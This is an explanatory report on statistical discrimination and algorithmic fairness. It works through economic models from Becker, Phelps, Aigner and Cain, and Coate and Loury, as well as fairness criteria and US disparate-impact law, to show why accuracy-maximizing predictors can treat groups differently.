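# Why accuracy-maximizing systems can discriminate, and what that implies for specifying values

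## What is discrimination without animus?

Discrimination without animus is unequal treatment of groups, or an unequal effect on them, by a decision-maker who neither dislikes nor favours any group. Employers, lenders and judges have to guess from the available evidence whether a person will do the job well, repay the loan, or come back to court for trial, because nobody can observe these things directly. If group membership, or something that tends to go with it, improves the guess, then a decision-maker who only wants to guess well has a reason to treat members of different groups differently. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1970s as statistical discrimination. It has returned with machine learning because engineers usually train predictive models solely to predict accurately.

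In everyday English, "to discriminate" usually means to do wrong, but researchers often use the word without that implication. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines it as different treatment of ostensibly equal people based solely on their observable identities. She notes that this leaves open in which respects the people must be equal, and whether they must be treated differently every time or only on average. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, also apply the word to unequal effects. One of their examples is Chicago's traffic cameras. In 2020, households in majority-Black ZIP codes received tickets at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white areas, although there is little reason to think that a camera distinguishes drivers by race. This report uses the word in the same broad sense,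 so calling a rule discriminatory means that it involves a difference in treatment or effect, whether or not that difference is wrong.

### Prejudice and inference

Gary Becker, of the University of Chicago, began the economic study of discrimination with prejudice. When he published *The Economics of Discrimination* in 1957, few economists considered the topic part of their field. He treated prejudice as a taste. His encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* defines its strength as the amount of income or other resources that a person will give up to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group. Suppose two workers each produce 30 dollars' worth of goods an hour, and the going wage is 30 dollars for members of one group and 26 for members of the other. An employer who still hires only from the first group gives up 4 dollars an hour for each worker. If the gap grew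 to 10 dollars, he might hire from the second group. *Taste-based discrimination* is treating people differently because the decision-maker dislikes or favours a group, even when doing so leaves him worse off.

That cost gives unprejudiced rivals an advantage, because they can hire equally good workers for less. With enough such rivals, the wage gap would close, as the economist Kevin Murphy explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015). The economist Kenneth Arrow objected, as Onuchic reports, that unprejudiced firms should eventually take over a competitive market, so Becker's theory seems to predict that the gap will disappear. Becker expected competition to weaken discrimination but not eliminate it, since customers can be prejudiced too and much of the damage happens in schools, before anyone looks for work. Later models include the effort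 of searching for a job. If some firms will not hire Black workers, a Black applicant has less to gain from continuing to search and will accept a lower wage, so even unprejudiced firms can offer one. Those firms discriminate without animus, though they can do so only because other firms are prejudiced.

*Statistical discrimination* is treating people differently because group membership, or something correlated with it, helps predict a trait that the decision-maker cannot observe directly. It requires no prejudice. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) describe ordinary profit-maximizing employers who know too little about each worker's productivity and fill the gap with what they know about the worker's group. In the two founding papers, Edmund Phelps (1972) took a difference between groups as given, while Arrow (1973) derived one from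 employers' expectations.

Competition should reduce discrimination based on taste, because an employer who indulges that taste earns less than he could. It gives a statistical discriminator no reason to change, because he would earn less if he stopped. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (Parkes, Vohra and colleagues, 2019), a report on a workshop of computer scientists and economists, notes that statistical discrimination may shrink or vanish once the decision-maker can learn more about the individual. It adds that, without such information, policies against statistical discrimination are less well understood than the effect of competition on prejudice.

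An intermediate case is an employer who bears a group no ill will but is mistaken about it, believing, for instance, that one in five of its members can do the job when the true figure is two in five. Bohren, Haggag, Imas and colleagues show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that a researcher who overlooks this possibility can mistake a false belief for prejudice or for accurate inference, because different mixtures of preference and belief produce the same observed behaviour. Discrimination is harder to object to when the employer's beliefs are correct, and a well-trained predictor comes closest to that case.

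### How a trained predictor reaches a decision

The example from here on is a simplified version of the hiring problem that Patty and Penn use. An employer has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The share of applicants who are qualified, called the group's *base rate*, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The employer cannot see who is qualified, only who has passed a test, which is an imperfect piece of evidence, or *signal*. In both groups, 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants pass. The employer hires everyone who passes.

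| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and hired (true positives) | 48 | 32 |
| Qualified and turned away (false negatives) | 12 | 8 |
| Unqualified and hired (false positives) | 8 | 12 |
| Unqualified and turned away (true negatives) | 32 | 48 |
| Total hired | 56 | 44 |
| True positive rate: share of the qualified who are hired | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of the unqualified who are hired | 8/40 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
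| Share of those hired who are qualified | 48/56 = 86% | 32/44 = 73% |
| Share of those turned away who are qualified | 12/44 = 27% | 8/56 = 14% |

A trained model can do the employer's guessing instead. Its *inputs* are whatever the employer records about an applicant, here the test result and perhaps the group. Its *target* is the recorded outcome it has to predict, such as whether a past employee received a good rating after a year. The target may differ from what the employer cares about, since a rating records only a supervisor's opinion, but for now we assume that the records are right and that past applicants resembled present ones. For each past case, the model produces a number between 0 and 1, its *predicted probability* that the person is qualified. A formula called the *loss* turns the distance between prediction and outcome into a penalty, and training adjusts the model to make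 the average penalty as small as possible.

A common loss is the squared error. Take all the people who share the same inputs, and let q be the share of them who turned out to be qualified. If the model assigns them the probability p, its average loss on them is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The slope of this expression is 2(p − q), so the loss is smallest when the model's prediction, p, equals q, the share of people with the same inputs who proved to be qualified. With the test result as its only input, the model will assign 80% to everyone who passed (80 of the 100 who pass in the two groups together are qualified) and 20% to everyone who failed. With the group as a second input, it will assign 86% or 73% to those who passed and 27% or 14% to those who failed, depending on their group, as shown in the last two rows of the table. It will treat the groups differently without being instructed to,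 because doing so lowers the loss.

A probability is not yet a decision. For that the employer needs a *threshold*, the predicted probability above which he hires. Suppose that hiring an unqualified person costs him a, and turning away a qualified one costs him b. Hiring someone whose probability is p then has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and turning that person away has an expected cost of pb. Hiring is the cheaper course when

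p > a / (a + b).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Maximizing accuracy treats them as equally bad, because accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and either error lowers it by the same amount. Patty and Penn give their employer this objective. Hiring a qualified applicant or rejecting an unqualified one counts as a success, and the opposite decisions count as failures. In the example, both versions of the model lead to the same hires, because 86% and 73% are above one half and 27% and 14% are below it. The employer gets 160 of 200 decisions right, an accuracy of 80%.

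Few real employers consider the two errors equally bad. Suppose a bad hire is three times as bad as a missed good one. The threshold rises to 3/4, which falls between 73% and 86%, so an employer who knows each applicant's group will hire those who passed from group A and nobody from group B. This reduces his total loss only slightly. Hiring everyone who passed would have meant 20 bad hires at 3 units each and 20 missed good ones at 1 unit each, or 80 units. Now he makes 8 bad hires and misses 52 good ones, or 76 units. Accuracy drops to 70%, and the 40 qualified members of group B lose any chance of the job to save 4 units, although the employer has nothing against them. The employer also treats the groups differently when missing a good applicant is the worse error. If it is four times as bad as a bad hire, the threshold is 1/5, and applicants who failed the test get the job if they belong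 to group A (27%) but not if they belong to group B (14%).

Choosing a threshold is therefore a judgement about what matters, made before anyone discusses fairness. For a similar reason, Parkes, Vohra and colleagues object to contrasting a vague idea of fairness with a supposedly objective measure of accuracy. False positives often rise when false negatives fall, and two models with identical error rates can make their mistakes on very different people.

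### Treatment and impact

In American law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, offers two ways to prove unlawful discrimination (UNC School of Government, *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration*, 2025). *Disparate treatment* is the use of group membership in a decision, and a claimant must show that it was intentional. *Disparate impact* is an unjustified unequal effect of a rule that does not mention groups. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (reprinted by Teaching American History), which held that the Act also reaches "practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation" unless they meet the test of business necessity. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Constitution's standard is narrower and requires intent, as the law firm Hinshaw's *Presidential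 Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* explains.

The law classifies discrimination differently from economics. An employer who turns away everyone in group B because 73% is below his threshold has no animus, but he deliberately uses group membership, so this is disparate treatment. The employer who hires everyone who passes the test uses no group information, but he hires group B at 79% of the rate for group A (44 against 56). Under the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, a ratio below four-fifths is evidence of adverse impact. The dispute would then depend on whether the test measures what the job requires. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the EEOC, argues that this old question applies equally to software that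 scores résumés.

An employer that tries to avoid liability for disparate impact can become liable for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which Patty and Penn discuss, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate was in line for promotion and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. Firefighters who had done well on the exam sued for disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court sided with them.

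It is unclear how much of disparate-impact law the federal government will keep enforcing. A 2025 executive order told agencies to give it low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race themselves. In the department's view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, and the claimant must find an alternative that works equally well with a less unequal result. The EEOC has sent its proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These actions don't change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law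 claims survive the opinion, and fourteen state attorneys general insist in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable.

### Fairness as something to compute

Computer scientists have tried to define equal treatment and equal effect more precisely, as conditions that anyone can check against a table like the one above. Different authors use different names for these conditions.

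*Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, means equal selection rates across groups. The employer who hires everyone who passes violates it, because he hires 56% of group A and 44% of group B. The criterion is simple and transparent, as Patty and Penn say, but a rule that ignores all the evidence, such as a lottery, can satisfy it.

*Equal opportunity* means that qualified members of each group are selected at the same rate (equal true positive rates). The employer meets this condition, at 80% for both groups. He also meets *equalized odds*, which additionally requires equal false positive rates (20% in both groups). Patty and Penn call equalized odds *error rate balance*.

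*Calibration* means that people given the same score have the trait equally often, whatever their group. If a pass counts as a score, the employer's test is not calibrated, because 86% of those who pass in group A are qualified, compared with 73% in group B. Patty and Penn use a similar criterion, predictive parity, which compares people who received the same decision instead of the same score. They suggest that different parties will care about different rows of the table. A qualified applicant wants to know her chance of getting the job, which is the true positive rate, while the employer wants to know what share of its new employees can do the work. If the hired members of one group are less often qualified, the employer also has a reason to keep distinguishing between the groups when deciding whom to promote and keep. It can be proved that, outside special cases, no imperfect predictor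 satisfies both calibration and equalized odds.

A *group-blind rule* gives the same decision to any two people who differ only in group membership. Patty and Penn call this anti-classification. Hiring everyone who passes is such a rule, as is hiring everyone. Group-blind rules are appealing because they prevent the crudest form of prejudice, but they don't guarantee equal effects, and Patty and Penn warn that in some situations they make effects more unequal. The model that receives group membership as an input produces calibrated scores of 86%, 73%, 27% and 14%, but an employer who acts on them with a threshold of 3/4 makes different decisions about two people from different groups with the same test result.

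## Why does the most accurate predictor treat groups differently?

The employer in the hiring example saw only a pass or a fail, but most evidence about people comes in degrees, such as an exam score or an interview rating, and the employer has to decide how far to trust it. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, worked out what happens when he trusts it exactly as much as its reliability warrants. Phelps compares him to a traveller in a strange town whose rule is to dine outside his hotel, because he expects the hotel's food to be worse at least half the time. He will sometimes miss the better dinner, but the rule is sensible if finding out about each restaurant is too much trouble. An employer who cannot cheaply learn more about each applicant has the same kind of reason to go by skin colour or sex.

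### The best estimate

Call an applicant's skill q. Within each group, skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. The employer sees only a signal, which is skill plus a random error:

signal = q + error.

The error averages zero and is unrelated to skill. Its variance is called the *noise variance*. The employer wants the estimate of q with the smallest average squared error, the same loss used to train the model in the hiring example.

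Suppose he uses a straight line, so that each extra point of signal adds w points to the estimate. By the standard formula for fitting a line, the best slope is the covariance of skill and signal divided by the variance of the signal. Because the error is unrelated to skill, the covariance is just σ², while the signal varies by σ² plus the noise variance. Therefore

w = σ² / (σ² + noise variance).

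The best line also passes through the group's average, where signal and skill both equal μ. That fixes its height, and the result is

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group mean.

With normal distributions, no curve predicts better than this line. The weight w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. If the test is perfect, w is 1 and the group mean has no effect, while if the test is worthless, w is 0 and every applicant's estimate is their group's mean. In between, an unusually high score is probably partly luck, so the best estimate lies between the score and the group mean. A model that has the group as an input will learn this formula by minimizing squared error on enough past cases. Two people with the same score will then get different estimates if their groups differ in the mean or in w.

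### Different averages, equally good signals

Phelps's first case has groups with different means and equally noisy signals. Let the mean be 100 in group A and 90 in group B, and let w be 0.5 in both. An applicant with a signal of 110 gets an estimate of

0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 100 = 105 in group A,

0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 90 = 100 in group B.

The gap is (1 − w) times the difference between the means, or 5 points at every score. An applicant from group B needs a signal of 120 to get the same estimate as an applicant from group A with a signal of 110. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) restated Phelps's model and pointed out that people of the same true skill get lower estimates, on average, if they belong to the group with the lower mean. Someone in group B whose true skill is 110 can expect an estimate of 100, while an equally skilled member of group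 A can expect 105.

Using the group makes the employer's predictions only slightly more accurate. If the groups are equally large and σ is 15 in each, the average squared error is 112.5 when he uses the group and about 118 under the best straight-line rule that ignores it. A model trained only to reduce error will use the group even for an improvement this small.

Phelps suggests that the means might differ because Black people and women grow up at a disadvantage in a hostile or prejudiced society. Employers' own decisions may also contribute to the difference.

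### Equal averages, unequal signals

Groups with the same average skill will also get different estimates if the signal is noisier for one of them. Fang and Moro mention that this could happen because employers and minority applicants find it harder to communicate. Aigner and Cain cite research from the early 1970s in which the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

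Suppose both groups have a mean of 100, and w is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A signal of 120 gives an estimate of 116 in group A and 110 in group B. A signal of 80 gives 84 in group A and 90 in group B. The employer discounts signals from group B more heavily, so group B's strong applicants look weaker than they are and its weak applicants look stronger. At a signal of 100, the two estimates are equal.

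Unequal noise has become the textbook second case, but Phelps added it only at the end, as "a further case". In his own second case, skill varied more widely among Black applicants. That raises w, so a Black applicant with a high score would rank above a white applicant with the same score. Aigner and Cain found this preferred assumption of his unappealing and built their models on unequal noise instead, as most later economists have done.

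The estimates are calibrated in both numerical examples, so an employer who compares them with his workers' actual performance will find no error to correct.

### Does the group lose on average?

Aigner and Cain objected that Phelps had not described economic discrimination. They define it as unequal pay for equal productivity, which a group suffers when its average pay is out of proportion to its average output. Suppose competition makes employers pay each worker his expected output. When the means are equal and only the noise differs, the average signal is 100 in both groups, and so are the average estimate and average pay. The high scorers in group B lose what its low scorers gain. When the means are 100 and 90, group B earns less on average, but it also produces less. Equal pay for equal scores would then underpay group A relative to its output. Aigner and Cain thought that what had gone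 wrong in this case happened before the labour market, in unequal schooling and training.

The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only group averages. Onuchic distinguishes discrimination between groups from discrimination between individuals, which occurs when two people with the same signal get different pay. Because group B's signal is noisier, a member with a skill of 120 can expect to earn 110, while an equally skilled member of group A can expect 116. Overpaying a less skilled member of her group does not compensate her. Phelps ended his paper by writing, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." Aigner and Cain themselves called it "profoundly disturbing" that, at every level of ability, people from the group with the lower mean earn less than equally able people from the other group. They took some comfort in the fact that employers learn more about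 their workers over time, which raises w.

The objection also assumes that employers care only about expected productivity. Aigner and Cain dropped that assumption to see whether an average gap would appear. They gave the employer a dislike of risk, described by the utility function

U(q) = a − b·e^(−cq), with b and c positive,

under which a shortfall in skill hurts him more than an equal surplus helps. With normal distributions, he does best by ranking applicants according to

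estimate − (c/2) × remaining variance,

where the remaining variance is the spread of true skill among people with the same score. It equals σ²(1 − w). With σ at 15, that comes to 45 in group A and 112.5 in group B. If c/2 is 0.04, the employer knocks 1.8 points off what he will pay each member of group A and 4.5 points off what he will pay each member of group B. The groups are equally skilled, but their average pay is now 98.2 and 95.5.

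Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect is large. Big firms can spread the risk over many workers, and the employers least averse to risk will bid up the wages of the underpaid group. A large wage discount would also make it profitable to develop a better test for that group. They thought risk aversion could not explain wage gaps as wide as those of the time, perhaps 10 to 30 percent between Black and white workers with the same schooling. The model also implies that, at low scores (below 91 in the example), the group the test measures less accurately earns more, and they knew of no data showing this.

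Later evidence is mixed. Under this model the pay gap should widen towards the top of the scale, and Aigner and Cain believed that it did. But Lang and Lehmann (2012), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, report that Black and white American men with high levels of education and high test scores earn similar amounts, while gaps remain among the less skilled. They conclude that models in which employers can observe one group's productivity better than another's can account for the pattern and size of wage gaps but do not address employment, which leaves a large difference unexplained. In 2008, 9.1% of Black men aged 25 to 54 in the labour force were unemployed, compared with 4.5% of white men.

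### Choosing from the top

Average pay is equal in the two groups because pay rises in a straight line with the estimate, but in hiring and admission an applicant either gets a place or doesn't. Suppose an employer takes everyone whose estimated skill is above 115, with the mean still 100 in both groups, σ at 15, and w at 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. In each group, 16% of applicants have a true skill above 115. The estimates vary less than the skills do, because the employer moves them towards the mean, and he moves them further in group B. Their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 15√w, or 13.4 points in group A and 10.6 in group B. About 13% of group A and 8% of group B are therefore selected. A member of group A needs a score of about 119, and a member of group B needs 130. An applicant whose true skill is 120 has a 57% chance of selection in group A and a 25%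 chance in group B, so the employer violates equal opportunity even though his estimates are as accurate as the evidence allows.

The gap depends on how selective he is.

| Cutoff for the estimate | Share of either group with skill above the cutoff | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Group A's share of those selected, if the groups are equally large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 49% |
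| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 115 | 16% | 13% | 8% | 63% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 84% |
| 145 | 0.13% | 0.04% | 0.001% | 97% |

When the cutoff lies below the average, the noisier group does better. The employer would hire an applicant he knew nothing about, and a vague signal gives him less reason to change his mind. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* calls a market like this, where employers try only to avoid the worst applicants, "lemon-dropping," and one where they look for the best "cherry-picking." Noise harms a group in cherry-picking markets, which include most of the positions people compete hardest for.

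Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, model employers who pick only the most promising applicants. Everyone in the model knows that the groups are equally able, and employers have no preference for their own group. But they can judge applicants who share their background better, because they pick up more signals from them. An employer who hires the best prospect from a large pool will therefore probably choose someone from his own group. As the number of applicants per place grows, the probability that the better-understood group fills every place approaches one, as Fang and Moro explain. The proof doesn't require the signals to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Cornell and Welch expect this discrimination to be most common and most persistent in work where quality matters a great deal but is hard to observe.

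Selection can also bring back the gap in average pay. Suppose the employer gives a senior post to everyone whose estimated skill is above 115, and these posts pay 50 more than that estimate. The average member of group A then earns 106.6 and the average member of group B earns 103.9. In a 2021 paper that Onuchic surveys, Chambers and Echenique study firms that assign each worker to the task that suits him best according to the firm's information. They find that equally skilled groups can end up with different average pay even if neither group's signal is more informative overall.

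### Rejecting an entire group

The most accurate predictor can also exclude a group completely, even when both kinds of error count equally. In the original hiring example, 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants passed the test. Suppose that only 15 of the 100 applicants from group B are qualified, instead of 40. Then 12 qualified and 17 unqualified applicants pass, while 3 qualified and 68 unqualified applicants fail. An employer who hires everyone who passes makes 20 errors, by hiring 17 unqualified applicants and rejecting 3 qualified ones. An employer who rejects everyone makes only 15. To maximize accuracy, the employer should hire only applicants who are more likely than not to be qualified, but just 12 of the 29 who pass (41%) are. The most accurate rule therefore rejects every qualified member of the group, including the 12 who passed the test.

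For this test, the threshold is a base rate of 20%, where equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people pass. Below it, the most accurate rule hires nobody from the group, whatever their results. Above 80%, it hires even those who fail. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the problem, because the rule classifies 85% of group B correctly while hiring nobody from it, and 80% of group A correctly while hiring 48 of the 60 qualified applicants.

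A poor signal can have the same effect as a low base rate. In an example by Patty and Penn, half of the men and half of the women are qualified, but the test classifies 80% of men correctly and only 60% of women. A bad hire costs the employer twice as much as a good hire brings in, so he hires only applicants who are at least two-thirds likely to be qualified. A man who passes has an 80% chance of being qualified and a woman who passes has a 60% chance, so he hires every man who passes and no women.

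Aigner and Cain describe the extreme version, in which a test measures white workers perfectly and gives no information about Black workers. The employer therefore estimates that every Black applicant is average. If the legal minimum wage equals the value of an average worker's output, the added cost of hiring makes these applicants unprofitable. The employer hires the better half of the white applicants and no Black applicants, although the groups are equally skilled. Aigner and Cain thought this model suited college admissions better than the labour market, where wages can usually adjust.

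### Are people's beliefs about groups accurate?

In all of these models, the employer knows the true averages and the true reliability of the signal. Aigner and Cain defended that assumption by arguing that competition should penalize employers for costly mistakes about a group, just as it does for costly prejudice. They thought mistaken beliefs explained lasting discrimination even less convincingly than prejudice did, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction in return for the money he loses.

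Economists have seldom checked whether the beliefs behind discrimination are correct. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, by Bohren and her colleagues, reviewed 105 empirical papers published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination, and almost half tried to determine whether it came from taste or statistical inference. Only seven tested whether the beliefs involved were accurate.

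The team then ran a hiring experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. 589 people from the United States and India acted as workers and answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. They learned that the average score was about 37, saw 20 workers' profiles each, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. The profiles gave age, gender, country and details such as a favourite film, but no scores. An employer who made a hire received one cent for every question the worker answered correctly, so wages in cents and scores in points are roughly comparable. Afterwards, the employers estimated the average score of each group.

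| Difference between groups | Wage offered (cents) | Actual score (points) | Score employers believed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Aged 33 or under minus over 33 | +0.54 | +0.37 | +1.84 |

The employers expected the Indian workers to do clearly better than the Americans, but the Americans did slightly better. They were right about which gender did better but guessed only a little over half of the true gap. Their stated beliefs show that most employers were probably trying to hire the better worker and had the facts wrong. A researcher who saw only wages and scores would instead conclude that the employers disliked Americans, since they offered them less for slightly better work. To test whether the employers had invented their beliefs to excuse their offers, the team paid half of them for accurate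 guesses, which hardly changed the answers.

This is one artificial task, with small stakes and no chance to learn from a bad hire. Firms that track their workers' output for years may do better, as Aigner and Cain expected. But feedback is often missing outside the laboratory too. An employer who underrates a group and so avoids hiring from it sees few of its members at work, and hiring more of them to test his opinion looks to him like a waste of money.

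### Why accuracy matters for the remedy

In the last stage of the experiment, the employers saw the true average scores before making offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indian workers fell by half, and by about four-fifths in the analysis that also controlled for other characteristics and for differences between employers. The discount for women grew from about 1.1 cents to about 1.7. The employers had underestimated the gender gap in scores, so learning the true averages gave them a reason to discriminate more. This increase was only marginally significant in the simplest analysis but clearer in the fuller one. The researchers did not measure beliefs again, and some employers may have changed their offers because they sensed what the researchers wanted.

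When discrimination rests on a false belief, correcting the belief makes decisions fairer and more accurate at little cost. When the belief is true, accurate information changes nothing, and when people have underestimated a real difference, it increases discrimination. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* warns that even a correction that shrinks the perceived gap can increase discrimination by drawing employers' attention to the gap.

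A model trained on correct and representative records already uses the true group averages, so there is no false average to correct. The remaining remedy that doesn't reduce accuracy is a better signal. In the example with means of 100 and 90, raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 in both groups cuts the gap between people with the same score from 5 points to 2. Where only the noise differs, giving group B a test as reliable as group A's removes the gap. In both cases the employer's average squared error also falls, from 112.5 to 45 for each group whose test improves. But someone has to develop and pay for the better test, and an employer who already makes the best use of a cheap one will do so only if the improved hiring is worth more to him than the test costs. In that calculation, the qualified applicants he currently turns away count only for the profit he could have made by hiring them.

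## Can an accurate prediction create the gap it reports?

The models so far took each group's skills as given. But people acquire many skills through schooling, training or practice, and how much they invest depends partly on the return they expect. If employers' treatment of a group changes that expected return, it can also change how skilled the group's members become.

Unequal noise is enough to start this process. In a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, which Fang and Moro summarize, workers choose how much to train before they apply for jobs, and employers then pay each worker their best estimate of his skill. An extra point of skill raises that estimate by only w points on average, where w is the weight the employer puts on the signal. Workers therefore train in proportion to w. If w is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, as in the earlier example, members of group B will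 train five-eighths as much as members of group A. The groups began with equal ability, but group B now has a lower average skill that employers can measure.

Arrow's 1973 paper did without even the difference in noise. His employers can see a worker's race for free but must pay to find out whether he has the skills for a skilled job. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and a check costs 10. If half of a group is skilled, the employer checks two workers for each skilled one he finds, which costs him 20, and competition pushes the skilled wage up to 80. If only a fifth of the group is skilled, he has to check five workers, and the wage is 50. In general,

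skilled wage = output of a skilled worker − (cost of a check / share of the group that is skilled).

Workers acquire the skill if it costs them less than the difference between skilled and unskilled pay. When employers expect few skilled workers in a group, they offer its skilled members less, so fewer of its members train and the expectation turns out to be right. Fang and Moro point out a gap in Arrow's argument. Unskilled workers earn nothing in the skilled job once the employer has checked them, but they could have earned a positive wage in the unskilled job, so none of them should apply for the skilled one.

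### Two accurate beliefs about identical groups

Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury gave the idea its standard form in 1993. They assume two groups that are identical except for their label. Each worker learns what it would cost him to become qualified, then decides whether to do it. Costs vary between people, but their distribution is the same in both groups. Employers can't see whether a worker qualified, so they use his group and the result of a noisy test to place him in either a skilled job or a simple one. Wages are fixed in advance, and the skilled job pays more.

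To interpret a test result, the employer combines it with the group's base rate, π:

probability of being qualified = π × q / [π × q + (1 − π) × u],

where q and u are the shares of qualified and unqualified workers who get that result. A higher base rate makes every result more encouraging, so the employer can accept weaker results. A worker who qualifies therefore slightly improves the prospects of everyone else in his group, but he has no reason to count that benefit when he decides.

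The worker compares his cost with

wage gain × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

because qualifying pays only to the extent that it raises his chance of the skilled job. If employers place everybody in that job, or nobody, there is no reason to qualify. The model is in equilibrium when the share of a group that qualifies, given how employers treat it, equals the share that employers assumed when they chose that treatment. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. If there are two of them, two identical groups can end up at different ones.

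Coate and Loury used a test with three results to show how this can happen. Only qualified workers pass, only unqualified workers fail, and some of each get an unclear result. Suppose half of the qualified workers and a quarter of the unqualified get an unclear result. Getting the skilled job raises a worker's wage by 1, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that job, a qualified worker earns the employer 1 and an unqualified worker loses the employer 3. The employer will therefore accept an unclear result only if the worker is at least 75% likely to be qualified, which requires at least 60% of the group to be qualified.

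If the employer accepts unclear results, every qualified worker gets the skilled job, and so does a quarter of the unqualified. Qualifying raises a worker's chances by 75 percentage points, so the 75% of the group whose cost of qualifying is below 0.75 qualify. If he refuses unclear results, half of the qualified get the job and none of the unqualified do. Qualifying then raises a worker's chances by only 50 points, so 50% of the group qualifies. Since 75% is above the required 60% and 50% is below it, each policy is correct given the share of workers who qualify under it.

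| Per 400 workers | Group A: unclear results accepted | Group B: unclear results refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 | 200 |
| Pass (all qualified) | 150 | 100 |
| Unclear result | 175, of whom 150 (86%) are qualified | 150, of whom 100 (67%) are qualified |
| Fail (all unqualified) | 75 | 150 |
| Placed in the skilled job | 325 (81%) | 100 (25%) |
| Employer's profit | 225 | 100 |

Everyone in this example has accurate beliefs, and no one can gain by acting alone. A member of group B who could qualify at a cost of 0.6 would expect only 0.5 in return. If an employer began accepting unclear results from the present members of group B, his profit on them would fall from 100 to 50. Yet everyone would be better off if group B were in group A's position. The employer would earn 225 from group B, and its members' average gain, net of the cost of qualifying, would rise from about 0.13 to 0.53.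 Economists call this a coordination failure. The model explains how the gap can last but not which group ends up disadvantaged. Fang and Moro say that people who use the model implicitly attribute that to history.

The two outcomes also depend on how much the employer loses from a bad placement. If he lost less than 2, he would accept unclear results even from a group in which only half are qualified, and the gap could not last. If he lost more than 6, he would refuse unclear results from both groups.

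### What a quota does to incentives

If employers' low expectations of group B cause the inequality, forcing employers to place the group's members in skilled jobs might break the cycle. Coate and Loury studied a quota that requires equal placement rates and found that it can either end the inequality or make it permanent.

In the table, 81% of group A and 25% of group B hold the skilled job. The employer can raise group B's share to 62.5% by accepting its workers with unclear test results. To close the remaining gap, he must either refuse some workers from group A with unclear results or place workers from group B who failed. Each worker from group A with an unclear result earns him 3/7 on average (a 6/7 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/7 chance of losing 3), while each worker from group B who failed loses him 3, which is seven times as much. But the quota compares the share of each group that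 is placed, so the number of workers affected depends on the size of the group. If group A makes up more than 87.5% of workers, it is more than seven times as large as group B, and lowering its share by one point affects more than seven times as many people as raising group B's share by one point. The employer then loses less by placing workers from group B who failed.

The employer must give the skilled job to half of the group B workers who fail the test. An unqualified member of group B now has a 62.5% chance of getting the job, and a qualified one is certain to get it. Qualifying therefore adds only 37.5 percentage points, and the qualified share falls from 50% to 37.5%. To keep the rates equal, the employer must then place 60% of those who fail. The qualified share falls to 30%, then to 27%, and settles at 25%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The employer meets the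 quota, and his low opinion of group B is still accurate, though lower than before. If the government lifted the quota, he would go back to refusing workers with unclear results.

In the model, this benefits the members of group B. They get the skilled job as often as group A and spend less on qualifying, so their average gain is 0.78, compared with 0.53 in group A. The employer bears the loss. This result depends on wages staying the same however unprofitable the workers are.

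With two groups of equal size, the same quota works. The employer accepts all of group B's unclear results and refuses about 43% of group A's. In response, 75% of group B and 64% of group A qualify, which cuts the difference between the groups from 25 points to 11. In the next round he has to refuse a few members of group B instead, and the difference shrinks to 5 points, then 2. Both groups approach 75%, where he would treat them alike even without the quota.

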